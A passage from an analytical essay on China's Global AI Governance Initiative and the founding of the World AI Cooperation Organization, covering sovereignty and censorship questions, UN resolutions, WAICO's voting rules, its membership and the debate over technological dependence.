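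Export controls probably explain only a small part of the exclusion, though. Most countries without a frontier laboratory also lack money, electricity or trained engineers, and if Washington dropped its chip rules, Alibaba would gain far more than a ministry in Malawi. These countries would benefit more from cheap models they can run themselves, many of which Chinese companies have supplied. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China called this a once-in-a-generation chance to "cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology.

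Customers' dependence on China will be determined partly by how they get access to its models. Zhang and Chen describe China's offer as open source combined with local deployment, in which the customer runs the model on its own territory. The October draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model this way, but not to sell access to the same model over the internet, where the supplier can cut the customer off. China would therefore place the tightest controls on the kind of access to its strongest models that gives other countries the most independence. The promised exemptions for open source could loosen these controls considerably, depending on how the ministry applies them.

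### A Chinese chatbot in another country

The sovereignty clause calls for obeying local law and not interfering in other countries' affairs. This sounds simpler than the equality clause, but it can be hard to apply to chatbots. China's rules for generative AI require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that harms "the nation's image", among other things. The rules cover services to the public in mainland China, not abroad. But if a Chinese company trains one model for both China and a country with few restrictions on speech, a student in the second country who asks about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square may get an evasion or the Chinese government's version.

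The company has probably broken no local law, because few free countries require a chatbot to give candid answers about history. It is harder to say whether the company has interfered. The initiative opposes using AI "for the purposes of" manipulating public opinion. A company that trained only one model to save money had no such purpose, but a government that encouraged the model's export because of its answers would. The student would receive the same answer in both cases, and an outsider could rarely prove whether that purpose was behind it.

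In the reverse case, an American chatbot in China that discussed 1989 frankly would break Chinese law, and under the initiative its supplier would have to change it or leave. The clause therefore protects a state with many speech laws much better than one with few. A free country could respond by passing a law, for instance one requiring political chatbots to disclose what they refuse to discuss. The initiative would then oblige the Chinese company to comply, even if this embarrassed Beijing. If the model were open-weight, local developers could also retrain it.

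The initiative doesn't define "manipulating public opinion" or name a court or international body to rule on it. Since suppliers should follow local law under the initiative, the host government is the most natural judge. It may use the term against a real foreign propaganda campaign, but it may equally apply it to an opposition party's chatbot or a model that accurately summarises foreign newspapers. Huang interpreted the clause as reflecting the fears of losing control that Chinese policymakers had voiced after ChatGPT's release.

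The Chinese wording also makes the clause less likely to cover a government's use of AI-written propaganda on its own citizens. The clause opposes using an AI "technological advantage" (技术优势) to sway opinion and spread falsehoods, and it appears in a sentence about interference in other countries.

### Taiwan's language model

Taiwan is developing its own large language model to reduce its reliance on Chinese models and training data. The developers are using Taiwanese government data, the languages of the island's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, which mainland China has replaced with a simplified script. Chinese scholars would call this sovereign AI if Indonesia did it. It is also close to what Xi recommended in July 2026, when he said that AI should not undermine "the cultural uniqueness of other nations".

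Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the Taiwanese effort, but she doesn't report any attempt to stop it. China would not strictly contradict itself by opposing it, because the initiative gives equal rights to countries and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. But the right then depends on whom China recognises as a country. It doesn't extend to a people or self-governing territory whose claim to statehood Beijing rejects, even if its language and culture face the threat Xi described.

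### Rights against the state

Equal rights to develop AI and respect for sovereignty both give rights to states. The initiative is much less clear about what individuals can demand of their own governments. Its privacy clause opposes "theft, tampering, leaking, and other illegal collection" of personal data, which covers hackers and careless companies but not a police force that the law allows to collect everyone's face scans. The initiative doesn't limit surveillance, protect free expression or give people a way to challenge decisions that officials make with AI.

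China has accepted stronger language elsewhere. In 2021 it signed a UNESCO text calling for an end to mass surveillance, which, as Huang points out, would have banned some of China's own practices. Two weeks after Xi's speech it also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists the protection of human rights among the issues to address. So the omission from the AI initiative was probably a choice about what to emphasise in a text that China wrote alone. That choice may not mean much, though, because the stronger wording in the UNESCO text does not seem to have changed Chinese practice.

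### Analysts and officials in late 2023

Most early commentators considered the political clauses the most important part of the document. Huang wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China had borrowed Western safety language while giving priority to its own access to AI and its sovereignty. He still called its appeal to the Global South "a powerful one" and urged Western governments to respond by offering developing countries safe access to AI. ChinaTalk's editor added that the call for open source was awkward because the CAC had just blocked Hugging Face, the American site where developers share open models. Chatham House connected the passage on coercion with the American chip rules and concluded that China was interested in helping with Britain's plans, "but not without conditions".

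Eto was less impressed by the text, which she said was "short" and "lacks depth". She expected China to treat rule-making as a competition, dismiss outside criticism of its domestic regulations as interference in internal affairs, and court developing countries. She still saw room for common rules on narrow matters such as watermarks for AI-generated images.

Chinese officials briefed foreign journalists on the initiative in Beijing on 24 November 2023. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* described such events as rare for Chinese AI policy and suggested that promoting the initiative may have become a performance target for several ministries. Reporters from the United States, Russia, Britain, Japan and Singapore attended. Liu Bochao of the industry ministry spoke warmly of the AI dialogue that Xi and Biden had agreed on that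 month. Gao Lin of the CAC defended the clauses on equality and supply chains by asking, "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?"

Gao's argument is more practical than the one from equal rights because it requires accepting only that a country shut out of a technology has less reason to cooperate in controlling it, not that China has a right to American chips. That claim is plausible, and Huang made a similar point about developing countries, but countries can cooperate without sharing access to technology. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while the West kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In September 2026, with the chip controls still in place, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne.

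## From the initiative to the World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization came out of the last of the AI initiative's eleven points. In it, China asked for more help and a larger voice for developing countries, and supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. China pursued its aims for developing countries at the UN, where most governments agreed with it, and worked on the institution mainly in Shanghai.

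### The 2024 UN resolution and its supporters

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 by consensus. China drafted it, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with "capacity-building", meaning the training, computing power, data and institutions that a country needs to make much use of AI. It covers only civilian AI and is not binding. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes it as connecting AI and sustainable development with national sovereignty. That may have been China's purpose, but the text can't have been very hard on the United States, which supported it less than nine months after tightening its chip controls.

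China presented an AI capacity-building plan in September 2024 and then, with Zambia, set up a Group of Friends on the subject at the UN. Basu counts eighty countries and UN bodies in the group. The group first met in December 2024, five months after the General Assembly adopted the resolution, although Basu credits the group with tabling it.

Some governments endorsed the AI initiative by name. Russia welcomed it in a joint statement with China in May 2024, and African governments did so in the declaration from their Beijing summit with China that September. Such statements require little of governments, and partners often welcome each other's initiatives in return. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc of ten states that includes China, Russia and India, issued a statement on AI. They welcomed China's UN resolution and its capacity-building plan,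 but also a separate resolution on AI in Central Asia, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The version in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* also mentions AI Journey, a Russian conference.

### Li Qiang's proposal and Xi's appeal

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the opening of WAIC on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. The conference issued a thirteen-point plan the same day, published in full in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan develops the themes of 2023 into more practical proposals on computing power, data centres, networks and data standards. It again treats the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, and it refers to the Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation that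 UN members adopted in 2024.

Li's proposal was much less detailed. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* in Outlook Business. He left its powers, budget and voting rules for later.

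Xi promoted the idea himself on 1 November 2025, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) treats this as a step towards WAICO. President Trump had met Xi two days earlier and flown home before the meeting began. Nine months later, five of the Asia-Pacific forum's 20 other members had signed up: Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei.

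China continued to take part in forums that included Western governments. The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and those contacts most recently led to the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a joint statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later, China and the United States both endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration, although according to Basu the American delegation concentrated on selling the "American AI stack", from chips upwards.

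### The founding agreement

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other governments signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It therefore has its own treaty and is not a UN agency.

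Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has reviewed WAICO's articles. The organization covers only civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, help members build capacity, coordinate their "governance rules and technical standards", encourage open-source work and bring global governance closer to the UN process. Magliveras thinks it might one day produce binding rules, but the functions he lists don't include the power to issue them, test models or inspect laboratories.

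The agreement creates two organs, a Council that makes decisions and elects its own chairperson, and a Secretariat that carries those decisions out. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. (For the original 29 members, Magliveras puts the number of votes needed at 13, but two-thirds of the required 20 is just over 13, so it would take 14.) China has no veto under this rule and could be outvoted, whereas it can veto substantive resolutions in the UN Security Council.

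WAICO will legally exist once three states have ratified the agreement. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification in a one-sentence decision on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China was the first state to ratify. Two more ratifications would therefore bring the organization into existence, even if most signatories took years to follow.

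This worries Magliveras, who calculates that a single vote could carry a decision in a three-member WAICO, though if two members attended and both voted, both would have to agree. But China and one partner could adopt the rules of procedure and set the dues before any of the other 35 signatories had a vote.

Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes of contributor and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn money from its projects and accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. Huawei or Google could donate on those terms. A member leaving WAICO must give at least a year's written notice and still owes any unpaid dues.

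The agreement doesn't specify the chairperson's powers, the Council's detailed procedures or how much each member will pay. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written after more countries joined at the end of July, reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the budget China will cover or whether a Chinese official will run the Secretariat, and these may matter more than the voting rule.

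### Members and absentees

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, six of them through diplomats posted to Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made 37. In November Guo gave the total as 38 without naming the newest member. SESEC sorts the 37 by region as follows:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
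|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa (13) | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
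| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

These countries have roughly 3.3 billion people, about 40% of the world's population, and more than two-fifths of them live in China. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all 29 original signatories as part of the Global South, but that stretches the term to cover Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Some WAICO countries are autocracies, but Brazil, South Africa, Senegal and Indonesia all hold competitive elections.

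The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and every member of the European Union are missing from the list. Magliveras suggests that the Europeans have no reason to join because they already have their own binding rules. That can't explain why large developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Bangladesh, are also missing, though one of them may be the unnamed 38th member.

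India is the most significant absentee. It was the only member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation that had not signed by August, although its leaders had joined the bloc's friendly statement on AI a year earlier. India has a border dispute with China and wants to speak for developing countries itself, which gave it reasons to stay out that have little to do with AI. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also absent. Both want large numbers of American chips and may not have wanted to risk their licences.

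If some countries stayed out because they feared penalties for joining, the evidence so far gives that fear little support. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are WAICO signatories and were among the five countries that Washington placed under new chip licensing rules in November 2026, but the other two, Singapore and Thailand, are not signatories. Thailand and Argentina had both backed China's joint text on the digital economy at the 2023 forum, but neither had signed up to WAICO by August. Joining an organisation is a bigger commitment than endorsing a statement. Even so, a Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South.

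### Beside the United Nations

WAICO does not fully match the 2023 text, in which China supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" about an institution. That wording can be read as placing only the discussions inside the UN and leaving the institution's status open. But WAICO didn't come out of UN discussions. Li proposed it at a Chinese conference, and governments signed on to it in Shanghai at China's invitation.

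Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That is a fair description of the history, since the initiative had called for an institution and for help to developing countries, but it does not give WAICO a UN mandate. In the same speech Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", which the UN comes much closer to providing than WAICO does.

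By then the UN had created two bodies of its own. The General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, a month after Li's proposal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In July they issued a preliminary report on the evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss the subject, held its first session the same month. Neither body can make rules, and Magliveras notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

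WAICO will offer governments more practical help than the UN panel, because it is designed to have a permanent staff, an income and projects. The UN panel would be a better source on how dangerous a new model is, because WAICO has no independent scientific body and China is its only member with laboratories near the frontier. The two could coexist. The Universal Postal Union, whose scale of dues WAICO borrowed, dates from 1874 and became a UN agency only in 1948.

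Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree positions with friendly governments and then take them to the UN. Thirty-eight countries would be about a fifth of the General Assembly, a useful start but far from a majority. Such coordination is not improper, and the European Union also does it before UN votes. But WAICO would then act as a caucus in UN debates as well as an organisation outside the UN, and China would have the largest say in what the caucus discussed.

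### The case for joining

China has tied WAICO to offers of help. Chatham House reports a plan for some 5,000 training places that China would provide through cooperation centres linked to the African Union, BRICS, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Some centres already exist, including one for BRICS in Shanghai and another with Laos, and Basu thinks WAICO will probably expand the network. The number of places is modest, since each of the African Union's 55 members would get only about 90 even if Africa received them all. The plan's value also depends on the length and type of training, because a place could mean a week of lectures or a year in a laboratory.

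The argument about voice is stronger. The UN advisory body that Guterres had announced just before Bletchley found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The state-run Economic Daily (2026) made the same complaint in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("Action Is What Counts in Global AI Governance"), which praised China's ratification. Lesotho has no vote in the G7 or in the small group that agreed on testing at Bletchley, but in the WAICO Council it will have the same vote as China. That vote won't affect American companies, but it could influence matters that WAICO controls, such as which projects to fund and which standards to recommend.

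Members may also gain a second supplier. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes Chinese officials and executives pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere at a UN conference. The head of a government-backed Chinese research institute told Semafor that "having a choice for the rest of the world is very important". He was promoting Chinese AI, but his point is sound, because a ministry that can credibly turn to Alibaba will probably get a better offer from Microsoft.

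### The case that WAICO spreads Chinese technology

Cronin sees the same offers as a danger in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*. He considers WAICO, the training, the open models and China's digital standards parts of one strategy, built on the digital side of the Belt and Road Initiative. He fears a "tech trap" worse than the debt trap he associates with Chinese loans. Wong (2026) argues in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can give its own companies an edge in foreign markets.

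Dependence could develop without any pressure from Beijing. Suppose Zambia's agriculture ministry wants a system that identifies crop diseases. WAICO's matching service finds a Chinese company with a suitable model, and Zambian engineers train on that model at a cooperation centre. Officials from several member states later draft a common standard for such systems and base it on the interfaces they already use. A Kenyan or European competitor must then redesign its product to sell in those countries. Each decision is reasonable, but together they give the Chinese company a lasting advantage.

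Basu adds the political risk that Chinese models may censor users abroad as well as at home. He also mentions allegations that China has spied through backdoors in exported infrastructure. Such spying would be a more serious problem than an awkward standard.

But the word "trap" goes too far. Economists still dispute whether China set out to create a debt trap, and a country that holds an open-weight model can retrain it, run it on its own machines or replace it. Washington also wants foreign customers to depend on its technology, as its delegation said openly in Delhi. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. The signatures two months later made that judgement out of date, but he was probably right that most of these governments want to deal with several powers at once and do not fully share Beijing's view of how a state should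 control technology.

SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will allow real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. The voting rule makes pluralism possible, because a third of the members present can block a Chinese proposal if consensus fails. Governments that want to use that power have a reason to ratify early, since the first few members will write the procedures for later members.
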